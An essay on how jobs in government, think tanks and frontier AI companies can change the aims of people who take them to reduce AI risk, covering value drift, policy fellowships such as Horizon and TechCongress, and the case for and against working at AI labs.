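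The fall was out of line with earlier trends and also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This makes it less likely that the connection looked more valuable than it was because senators left when their circle was losing influence anyway. In a 2010 column, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues gave a slightly lower estimate of 20%, or $177,000 a year.

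Clients pay for connections, but the amount they pay is a poor measure of whether any law changed. Some of the other 76% of revenue also pays for connections, because lobbyists know more than one politician. For someone on the indirect route, the study shows that years in a Senate office can build valuable connections, but that part of their value depends on one person staying in power. In the break-even model, a 24% loss just as the investor becomes productive would raise the multiple she needs after four years from 2.7 to about 3.6. A staffer who still works for the senator has more to lose than a lobbyist, because her job usually ends when he leaves office.

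In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (2017), Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan linked House members whose offices had employed the same senior staff in different Congresses. Linked members were more alike than expected in how they voted and how effective they were as legislators. This could be because staff carry knowledge and habits from office to office, or because they tend to move between members who are already alike. Statistical controls can only partly rule out the second explanation.

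Both studies support the idea that individuals and their relationships matter in Congress. They give much less support to the hope that one staffer can move a decision in a direction that her boss and his allies don't already favour. That is harder than getting a client a meeting or running a second office the way she ran the first.

### How the job changes the person

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war did so little to stop it. Many of them had what the indirect route aims for, including good training, high ideals and access to the president.

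One reason was what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's main asset was a reputation for being effective, and arguing against the mainstream put it at risk. Officials gave way on the current issue so they could be useful on later ones. Even senior men whose wealth, fame and place in history were already secure kept quiet. They rarely resigned in protest, because by staying they might prevent a few bad things.

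Hollander's theory suggests why the trap is so hard to notice for the people in it. If people lose less standing by objecting once they have more credit, they nearly always have a reason to wait another year. A staffer who would lose half her standing by objecting today might lose only a tenth of it after her next promotion. But by then the bill may have passed, and she will have spent another year getting used to keeping quiet. Employees in ordinary companies face the same choice. CGO Insights describes a woman who wanted to lobby for on-site child care. She feared that she would lose a promotion if she spoke up, but also that waiting for seniority would put off her concerns for too long.

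Officials who did speak up could also become harmless. When Undersecretary of State George Ball expressed doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to be the in-house devil's advocate, and they asked for his objections from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having objected and that the others felt good about having listened. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own boss used to call him a "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance. He allowed that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. But a safety adviser has reason to wonder whether she is in Ball's position if her company always hears her out and never changes its plans.

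Senior officials also used the doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter with long experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, answering critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

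Part of Thomson's account supports the indirect route. As an issue became more sensitive and rose through the bureaucracy, overworked senior generalists took over from the specialists. In a crisis over AI, a trusted chief of staff might be in the room while the government's best AI expert is not. But Thomson also saw "can-do guys", loyal and energetic fixers, replace the more pessimistic experts. If the same thing happened with AI, the people closest to the decision would be the least inclined to object.

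Thomson was one witness to one war, and he had his own part in it to explain. Vietnam was also an extreme case, in which the president had staked a great deal on one policy. But the trap Thomson described can arise wherever an institution rewards agreement and its people expect to be more useful later. People who take the indirect route plan on being more useful later.

The people described so far hid their beliefs but kept them. A job can also change what people believe, most obviously through pay. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them according to the settlement they reached. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. The facts were the same, but people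 who already had a side read them in its favour. Someone who studies the evidence on AI risk after joining an AI company has far more at stake than these participants did, especially if she holds equity.

Colleagues also influence people's views. A new employee at an AI company spends her days with clever, sincere people who think the risk is manageable. She hears their best arguments many times and the opposing arguments less and less. Language can have a similar effect. Thomson recalled officials discussing bombing in terms such as "systematic pressure" and "targets of opportunity". After he left to teach in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he was shocked to realise that the students around him might be some of the numbers on the planners' charts.

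Identity may be the most gradual influence. Belonging to two groups that disagree is uncomfortable, and CGO Insights warns that people often end the discomfort by leaving or assimilating. Someone who assimilates may gain an insider's position but become less likely to use it for the cause that brought her there. According to Glessmer, tempered radicals often feel more isolated as they rise, and both sides may accuse them of hypocrisy. Glessmer wrote a long paragraph about her own experience of this but decided not to publish it because it might risk the insider status she had worked for.

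### Drift or a change of mind

People should change their minds when they learn something, so a view that a person's earlier self would have rejected isn't necessarily a sign of value drift. Someone who enters government to ban large AI models and decides after three years that a ban would backfire may simply be better informed. Her earlier opinion counts for little if she formed it without seeing the evidence. A fairer test is whether she would have reached the same view if she had seen the evidence but not had the job.

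Suppose an engineer joins a frontier AI company to work on safety, believing there is a one in four chance that AI will escape human control. Four years later, she puts the chance at one in twenty. She has moved to a product team and thinks the company should release models faster. She says that she had predicted two serious failures by now and that neither has happened. Her pay has also tripled, and most of her friends work at the company.

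Her change of belief could be sound. Going from one in four to one in twenty shifts the odds from 1:3 to 1:19, so her evidence has to be about six times as likely if AI is controllable as if it isn't. If her two failed predictions are independent, each has to be about two and a half times as likely. That is reasonable if an uncontrollable system would probably have shown the failures she predicted by now. If such a system would behave well until it was much more capable, the absence of those failures is weak evidence, and she should have changed her estimate much less.

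The engineer's change of job is harder to defend. A one in twenty chance of losing control of AI is still enormous, and when she joined the company she would have thought reducing it was worth a career. Unless she can explain why she is no longer needed in safety work, or why faster releases would lower the risk, her plans have changed more than her beliefs justify, and the excess looks like drift.

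She may be unable to check this with an outsider, because the test results are confidential. She has also seen mostly evidence that the company chose to collect. But keeping her estimate at one in four for all four years wouldn't have proved her integrity, because she would also have been under social pressure from her friends in AI safety, who might have been disappointed in her for changing it.

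### How many people leave

Nobody seems to have followed people into influential posts and recorded whether their aims changed. The closest data are on people who leave effective altruism. In 2018, Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the organisation Charity Entrepreneurship, looked at 38 people he had known in the movement about five years earlier. Sixteen had been devoting roughly half of their time or money to it, and 22 about a tenth. Around half of the 38 had since left or become much less involved, and the share was higher among those who had committed less. These figures cover only Savoie's acquaintances and rely on his own judgment of who was still involved.

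A larger dataset gave similar results. The research group Rethink Priorities used the annual EA Survey, which had about 2,600 respondents in 2018, to estimate that roughly 60% of people were still involved after four or five years. This method counts anyone who stops filling in surveys as having left. When Todd collected more figures in 2020, he found that people who had been deeply involved were much less likely to leave. This fits Savoie's pattern, and it matters because those are the people most likely to plan a career around reducing AI risk.

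If half of a group leaves in five years, it loses about 13% of its members a year. Raising drift from 5% to that rate, with a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI, more than doubles the four-year threshold in the break-even model, from 2.7 to about 5.8. But people can leave the movement without giving up on AI risk. A Senate staffer might stop attending EA events to protect her reputation and still pursue her original aim, while someone who attends regularly may have talked herself into a job she would once have refused. People also drop out because they have children, fall ill or run short of money, which can end their efforts without changing their values. The rates are therefore a rough warning, and they could be too high or too low for people in influential posts.

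Researchers could learn more by asking applicants to a policy fellowship to write down their aims and what would change their minds, then interviewing them again five years later. Comparing those who got a place with those who narrowly missed one would help separate the effect of the job from ordinary ageing.

### Safeguards

One common suggestion is to write down the conditions for leaving a job before taking it. An employee might decide to resign if her company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests, or if she has raised a serious concern three times without a change in policy. The Babcock experiment gives some support to doing this early, since people judged the evidence more evenly before they knew which side they were on.

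In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had decided in advance when, where and how they would act. Most of the goals studied were far simpler than giving up a career, though.

Adding a penalty may help a little more. In an experiment in the Philippines published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. But only 11% signed up, and the people who most need a binding promise may be the least willing to make one. A nicotine test also gives a clear result, whereas an employee can usually argue that her company hasn't quite crossed the limit she set.

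Written conditions are weakest against gradual change. Over five years, the company could become a place she would never have joined without doing anything bad enough to trigger them. A condition can also be wrong, because she knew less about the job when she wrote it, so it may work better as a trigger for a review than as an order to resign. She could agree to show her original reasons to two people outside the company within a week of a condition being met, and to change the conditions only after a month's delay, so that she can't rewrite them on the day they apply.

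Advisers are useful only if they are free to disagree. Friends who share her concern about AI will notice if she loses interest in it, but they may also treat a justified change of mind as betrayal. It makes sense to include someone who cares about her and has no stake in the company or the AI safety community. Meyerson and Scully's tempered radicals kept strong ties inside and outside their organisations, partly for support and partly so they could keep talking to each group in its own terms. It is unknown whether advisers reduce drift.

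The engineer could also argue against herself. In a 1997 follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of the pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Once a year, an employee at an AI company could write the strongest case that her work is making things worse, respond to it, and ask an adviser whether her response answers it.

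Savings are a simpler protection. An employee who can live for a year without a salary is freer to leave, and by Hirschman's argument her managers have more reason to listen to her while she stays. She also has less need to believe that staying is right. She can keep that freedom more easily if her spending doesn't rise with her pay.

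## Posts in government and policy

People with no policy experience can get posts in Washington through policy fellowships. An outside organisation pays fellows' salaries for a year or two while they work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main programme for people who know about AI, the Horizon Fellowship.

Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, got the idea for its fellowship while recruiting for Jason Matheny's think tank, CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship reduces the risk because the employer can try someone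 out at a donor's expense.

### From a grant to a government job

Horizon's first donor was Open Philanthropy, which gave $2.9 million in seed funding. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reports a further gift to Horizon of $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple were also Open Philanthropy's main backers, so both sums came from the same fortune.

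Horizon's funding is hard to trace through public records. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, lists only $3.9 million in total contributions to Horizon for 2023, so most of the Good Ventures gift was probably booked in other years. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage charitable accounts for other donors, so the tax filings don't show whose money it was.

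According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), an engineer with five years' experience who applies to Horizon by the deadline of 30 August 2026 first goes through an interview, a reference check and a short paid work test. Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November. If she gets one, she trains part-time from home from January to March 2027, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May she chooses which organisations to approach, and Horizon introduces her and helps her prepare for interviews. She starts work that summer, and Horizon pays her $130,000 a year.

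Her first term would end in the summer of 2028, nearly two years after she applied. That is a short investment by the break-even model's standards, but it is most of the time left if Jack Clark is right that AI research will probably be automated by the end of 2028.

Horizon now has a faster programme for people with relevant experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes it as sending them to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Ordinary fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior ones at least $250,000. In 2023, when most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The new pay fits that aim poorly, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 and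 a senior fellow who wanted to stay would probably have to take a large pay cut.

An engineer who joined a congressional office would find very few colleagues who specialise in AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who write briefings that members' aides adapt to their boss's priorities. The engineer might write some of those briefings or suggest questions for a hearing. She might also check whether a bill's definition of a powerful model covers the systems its sponsor is worried about, and she may be the only person in the office who would notice if it didn't.

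The office may hire the fellow when her term ends. For example, Rahul Hebbar was in the 2025 class of TechCongress, an older fellowship that places technologists in Congress. He worked with the Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the committee then gave him a permanent job covering export controls on new technology. But a permanent committee job may not last, because the majority party hires most committee staff, and Democrats are due to take over the House in January 2027.

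### What the host controls

Fellows paid by outside organisations are common in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists many programmes, including ones for health experts, enlisted members of the Air Force and child development researchers.

The legal basis for placements in federal agencies is usually the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets an agency borrow someone from a state government, a university or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The agency and the home organisation agree on who pays the salary, and a nonprofit can cover all of it. The Act applies mostly to executive-branch agencies and to a few congressional bodies such as the Library of Congress, although press reports on Horizon say that it also covers Capitol Hill. In members' own offices, House and Senate ethics rules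 matter more.

Horizon promises in its announcement that the host organisation will fully supervise and direct the fellow's work. If she thinks a bill should cover models that companies use only internally and the senator she works for disagrees, she has to draft it his way. Horizon still controls who gets into the programme, what the training covers and which introductions it makes.

A fellow on loan to an agency is also subject to the federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars her from working on matters in which she or her employer has a financial stake. She couldn't take part in deciding whether Horizon gets a federal grant, for example. But the law doesn't treat a donor's opinions as a financial stake, so she can work on export controls even if the donors who fund her salary have strong views on them.

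### How many stay

Horizon's figures are easy to misread because it does much more than run a fellowship. According to one of its job advertisements on Mediabistro, which highlights its 2025 year in review, Horizon has supported more than 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting. Its careers website has had over 150,000 users. The fellowship is far smaller. According to the same advertisement, it has placed more than 100 experts. An early 2026 advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, puts the number of fellows who have received full-time placements since 2022 at more than 80. The larger number may include people who had been selected but had not yet started.

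According to the Washington Examiner, nine of the fellows went to congressional offices held by Republicans and six to offices held by Democrats. Others went to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's chief science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member. Horizon has not tied itself to one party, so a change of government should do less damage to its network.

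Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge put the share at 100% in an earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when Horizon had placed about 50 people, but thought it was too early to judge how the fellowship had affected their careers. Both figures include jobs at think tanks as well as in government.

TechCongress uses a narrower measure, the share of its fellows who become full-time congressional staff. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed in Congress (27%) had done so, according to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). More than two thirds stay in the public sector. Horizon counts a fellow who moves to a think tank as a success, while TechCongress's 27% excludes even those who join a federal agency, so these figures don't show that Horizon does better.

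A high percentage also doesn't show that a fellowship changed anyone's career, because people who apply for one already want to work in government. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) addressed this by comparing fellows with finalists who just missed out. It followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four other American programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows, for up to nine years after they applied. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed but lasted at least eight years.

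Of the finalists, 57% worked in government at some point afterwards anyway. If Horizon's effect is similar, about 30 of every 100 fellows are in government a year later because of the programme. That is still a large effect for a programme that lasts a year or two, though the finalists may have been slightly weaker candidates. The effect is also only on employment, and a former fellow could stay in government for eight years without changing a decision about AI.

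### A senator, a fellow and a chip bill

The Washington Examiner's most specific example of possible influence involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced AI chips. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. During the fellowship, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

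There is good reason to suspect that the fellow helped. Senate offices are small, and one with a technology expert would probably show her a bill about chips. Horizon's profiles of its fellows describe one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

But Banks didn't need a fellow to make him worry about China. Before he entered the Senate, he had served on the House committee set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Fellows and offices also choose each other, so a senator who already planned to restrict chip sales would look for a fellow who could help. If Banks had such plans, they would explain the fellow's placement at least as well as the fellow's influence would explain the bill.

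Coincidences of this kind are also easy to find. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a Republican colleague released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most capable models. Trahan hosts a TechCongress fellow that year, but TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the fellow's subject as consumer protection, with a focus on privacy. Nine of the 15 fellows in that class list AI among their subjects, so several of their hosts will probably introduce AI bills whatever the fellows do.

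The fellow in Banks's office probably did some work on the GAIN AI Act, and Banks would probably have introduced something like it anyway. The fellow might have changed an important detail, such as which chips it covered. Dated drafts or an account from someone in the office could show whether this happened, but neither is public.

Even if the fellow wrote the whole measure, the effect so far is small. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final defence law in December 2025. But Irwin reports that by October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was co-sponsoring three bills to tighten export controls, which Congress might add to the next defence law.

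### The conflict-of-interest charge

Politico published the first big story about these fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

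The placements were well chosen. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) adds that another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies. The researcher Deborah Raji objected that only a few large companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the ones in Open Philanthropy's network.

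Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its staff in Congress, where they might write the industry's rules. "That is a conflict of interest," he said.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the work entirely to the host. Its fundraising rules bar money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence a particular policy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that the funder had any say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article otherwise hostile to both organisations.

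Stretton's description fits Horizon only loosely, because Horizon's main early donor was a philanthropic funder, not an AI company. But Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule that favoured established AI companies could have made him richer, whatever his motives.

Horizon's reply is convincing on the accusation that donors give fellows orders, for which nobody has produced evidence, but weaker on selection. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe doesn't need to instruct anyone if the programme attracts people who already share that worry, and effective altruist career advisers have directed many such people towards policy fellowships. It is unclear how far this has happened at Horizon. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views vary widely, and some fellows have published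 essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The defence also creates a problem for anyone who sees fellowships as a way to reduce AI risk. If fellows only do what their hosts already want, the critics have little to fear, but the donors get little direct influence for their money. Donors would have to hope that better-informed offices make safer decisions, or that former fellows gain more influence later. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser credited people in such careers with much of the progress on export controls. Horizon can fairly say that it doesn't direct its fellows towards those policies, but it can't as easily deny that its donors have reason to expect them.

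TechCongress has a stronger safeguard. It accepts no corporate money and takes no more than a quarter of its budget from any funder, so it could withstand the loss of any one of them. Horizon began with a single dominant donor, though it has since found others. A simple reform would be for every host office to publish what each fellow works on and who pays her, including the original donor behind any giving account. Voters could then judge the arrangement, and fellows could answer suspicions that they are hiding something. But disclosure might also reduce fellows' access now that the Trump administration is attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports.

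Congress would still face outside influence without the fellows. House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the fall came in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third. Lenhart, a former congressional aide, says lobbyists now heavily influence many bills and write some of them. Technology companies have also paid for fellows. In late 2023, Politico reported on six AI fellows in Senate offices whose programme had support from companies including Microsoft and Google.

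The best alternative is for Congress to pay for its own experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recommends this as a way to rely less on fellows and industry briefings. Lenhart's example of what enough staff can do is a House subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, which collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people over 16 months. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs its own permanent expertise and that fellowships aren't a long-term solution. Moran has taken a small step by recruiting an AI fellow directly into his office for 2027.

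### Think tanks and senior office

A fellow can improve a bill but rarely decides whether there will be one. Matheny took a slower route closer to that decision by building an institution that officials rely on and then moving from it into government.

He founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Within about two years, several of its staff had joined the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan became a White House adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra led technology policy at the National Security Council. Saif Khan, who had argued at CSET for limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips, also went to the White House. In October 2022 the administration imposed strict controls on both the chips and the machines. Khan's case is better evidence of influence than the Banks case, because he published his proposal before the government adopted it. But officials had their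 own reasons to act against China, and the Trump administration had already restricted some sales.

RAND, where Matheny worked next, contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Shortly before Biden signed it, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of its safety tests.

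"Informed" is a modest claim, and Matheny made it to his own employees. But RAND had the advantages that the indirect route is supposed to provide: decades of credibility with the government, people who had worked in the White House, and a specific proposal ready when officials wanted one.

The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and nobody has reinstated it. Nunn and Lugar's programme to secure Soviet weapons survived several changes of president because Congress had put it into law. For someone deciding where to use their influence, an executive order is therefore worth much less than a statute, unless only the next few years matter. The order did have some lasting influence, as California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers.

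The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024 it named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and was well known for taking the risk of an AI takeover seriously. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage NIST's objectivity, and some complained that the hiring process was rushed. No mass resignation became public.

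The objection to Christiano's appointment at NIST had some merit, even though he was plainly qualified. Companies and courts trust NIST's standards partly because the agency has a reputation for neutrality, and it could lose that reputation if people thought a movement had placed one of its members there. An appointment can therefore give someone authority, but the way it happens can also make colleagues less willing to follow them.

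In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. That June the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The centre kept testing models, so some of the capacity that Christiano and Kelly had built survived the change in policy.

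Britain offers a more encouraging case. In 2023 its Conservative government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", to chair a new taskforce on advanced models. The taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute that November. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as research director, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute dropped bias and free speech from its remit but continued to work on the risks that had brought Irving and Leung there, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Both stayed on, and later that year Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

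## Jobs inside AI companies

Irving and Leung knew how companies build and test advanced models, which hardly anyone in government did in 2023. A frontier AI company is still the best place to learn this. But its staff are also building the systems that people on the indirect route worry about, so someone who takes a job there for the experience may make the problem worse while learning about it.

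The most detailed guide to this choice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which was substantially updated in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It concludes that such a job is the best option for some readers and could be extremely harmful for others. The guide draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers well informed. The first asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. 80,000 Hours deliberately chose people with a range of views, so the replies can't show where most experts stand. The guide also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

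### What an employee can do

The jobs 80,000 Hours recommends at AI companies are mostly in security, safety research and company policy. Some require much more influence over the employer than others.

Security work depends least on whether a company's managers care about catastrophic risk. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Preventing that theft lowers the risk, and managers who never think about catastrophe still have reason to support this work because they want to protect their property. 80,000 Hours guesses that the work is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is.

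A safety researcher at an AI company gets stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she would have outside. She needs her manager to approve the project and the company to let her publish, but she doesn't have to change the company's strategy. If she publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, rival companies can use it too. Her company will readily adopt a technique that improves the product. She needs influence when a technique would make the product slower or delay its release, because the company may hesitate to adopt it.

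Policy work depends on influence from the start. Someone has to decide which tests a new model must pass, write up the results and object if the model fails. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, complaining that the rush from one launch to the next left too little time to be careful. Robinson had a formal part in every major launch, but the people who write safety reports don't usually set launch dates.

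An employee might also hope to change the company's culture. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested that a good employee could become part of her organisation's "conscience", though she would influence few specific decisions unless she was very senior. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours kept this idea but warned that influencing culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for taking the job. It treated such influence as a bonus for someone whose work is useful anyway. It also said that criticism is more persuasive from a high performer, and that bad arguments for caution can make caution look foolish.

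This closely resembles Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credit. At an AI company, a safety researcher earns a hearing by doing good safety research, but an engineer who trains larger models earns one by making them more capable. She therefore adds to the danger in order to be able to object to it later.

Someone who takes a job at an AI company to learn things she can use elsewhere doesn't need influence there, as long as she eventually leaves. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people these jobs offer some of the best career capital for work on AI safety, and that early in a career this can matter more than the job's direct effect. Opponents reply that these companies hire so selectively that anyone who gets a research job could already do good research somewhere else. They are probably right about technical skill, but less so about knowledge of how an AI company decides whether to release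 a model, which is difficult to learn from outside.

### Does the work bring the danger closer?

The main argument against joining a frontier AI company is that most jobs there add to the risk, because they speed up progress towards transformative AI and leave less time to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful".

Most jobs at AI companies speed up AI progress, either directly, as when engineers train bigger models, or indirectly, as when salespeople, recruiters and fundraisers help bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next model. 80,000 Hours advises its readers to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

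Jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk are the exception, although they can also speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Many researchers consider it a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of such research still lowers the risk on balance, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about which research has. Opponents of joining AI companies say the companies will use all of this research to make better products. Both views may be right. A technique that makes models more obedient can lead to the next model sooner and still be worth having, provided it also works on systems far more capable than today's, but nobody yet knows which techniques will.

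In August 2024, 80,000 Hours also thought that training ever larger models sped up progress the most, while refining a finished model or building applications on it did less. That was reasonable then, but companies have since got much of their improvement from reinforcement learning after the initial training, so an engineer can't assume that a job refining models is harmless.

One reply to the second premise is that going slower now could make progress more abrupt later. If companies hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, somebody could eventually use all that computing power at once, and society would have less time to learn from weaker systems. But companies order chips because AI sells, so slower progress would probably mean fewer chips. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has made this argument for speed while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large computing ventures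 of his own. The argument also weakens as transformative AI gets closer, because it favoured speed only in the early years. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, going faster now brings abrupt progress sooner.

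Another reply is that a careful company in the lead is safer than a careless one. It could set standards, share its safety research and warn governments credibly. This justifies joining only if the company is more careful than its rivals, stays that way under pressure, and uses its lead for something they wouldn't do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working on how to train AI models, doubted that this was happening. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". A careful company in the lead also gives its rivals a reason to speed up. And only one of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can be the most careful, so this argument can't justify joining all three.

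Some people accept both premises but say that one employee hardly matters. An anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field. If that is literally true, a researcher who joins for ten years brings transformative AI forward by about 15 hours. If each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point (an invented number), losing 15 hours would raise that chance by about one in 60,000. In a world of eight billion people, that is equivalent in expectation to more than 130,000 deaths.

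A tiny share of an enormous harm is therefore still serious, and a small contribution to safety could likewise be worth a great deal. The adviser thought that what such a researcher learned, and her later chance to shape norms, would outweigh the damage. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule this out, but it distrusts the reasoning because people could use it to justify almost anything. It recommends trying hard to build the same career capital somewhere else first.

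### Would someone else do it anyway?

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the common defence that a company will fill a harmful job regardless of who turns it down. The person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up, so she would do the harmful work better. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talented people. There is also a common-sense moral case for refusing to do harm even if someone else would do it.

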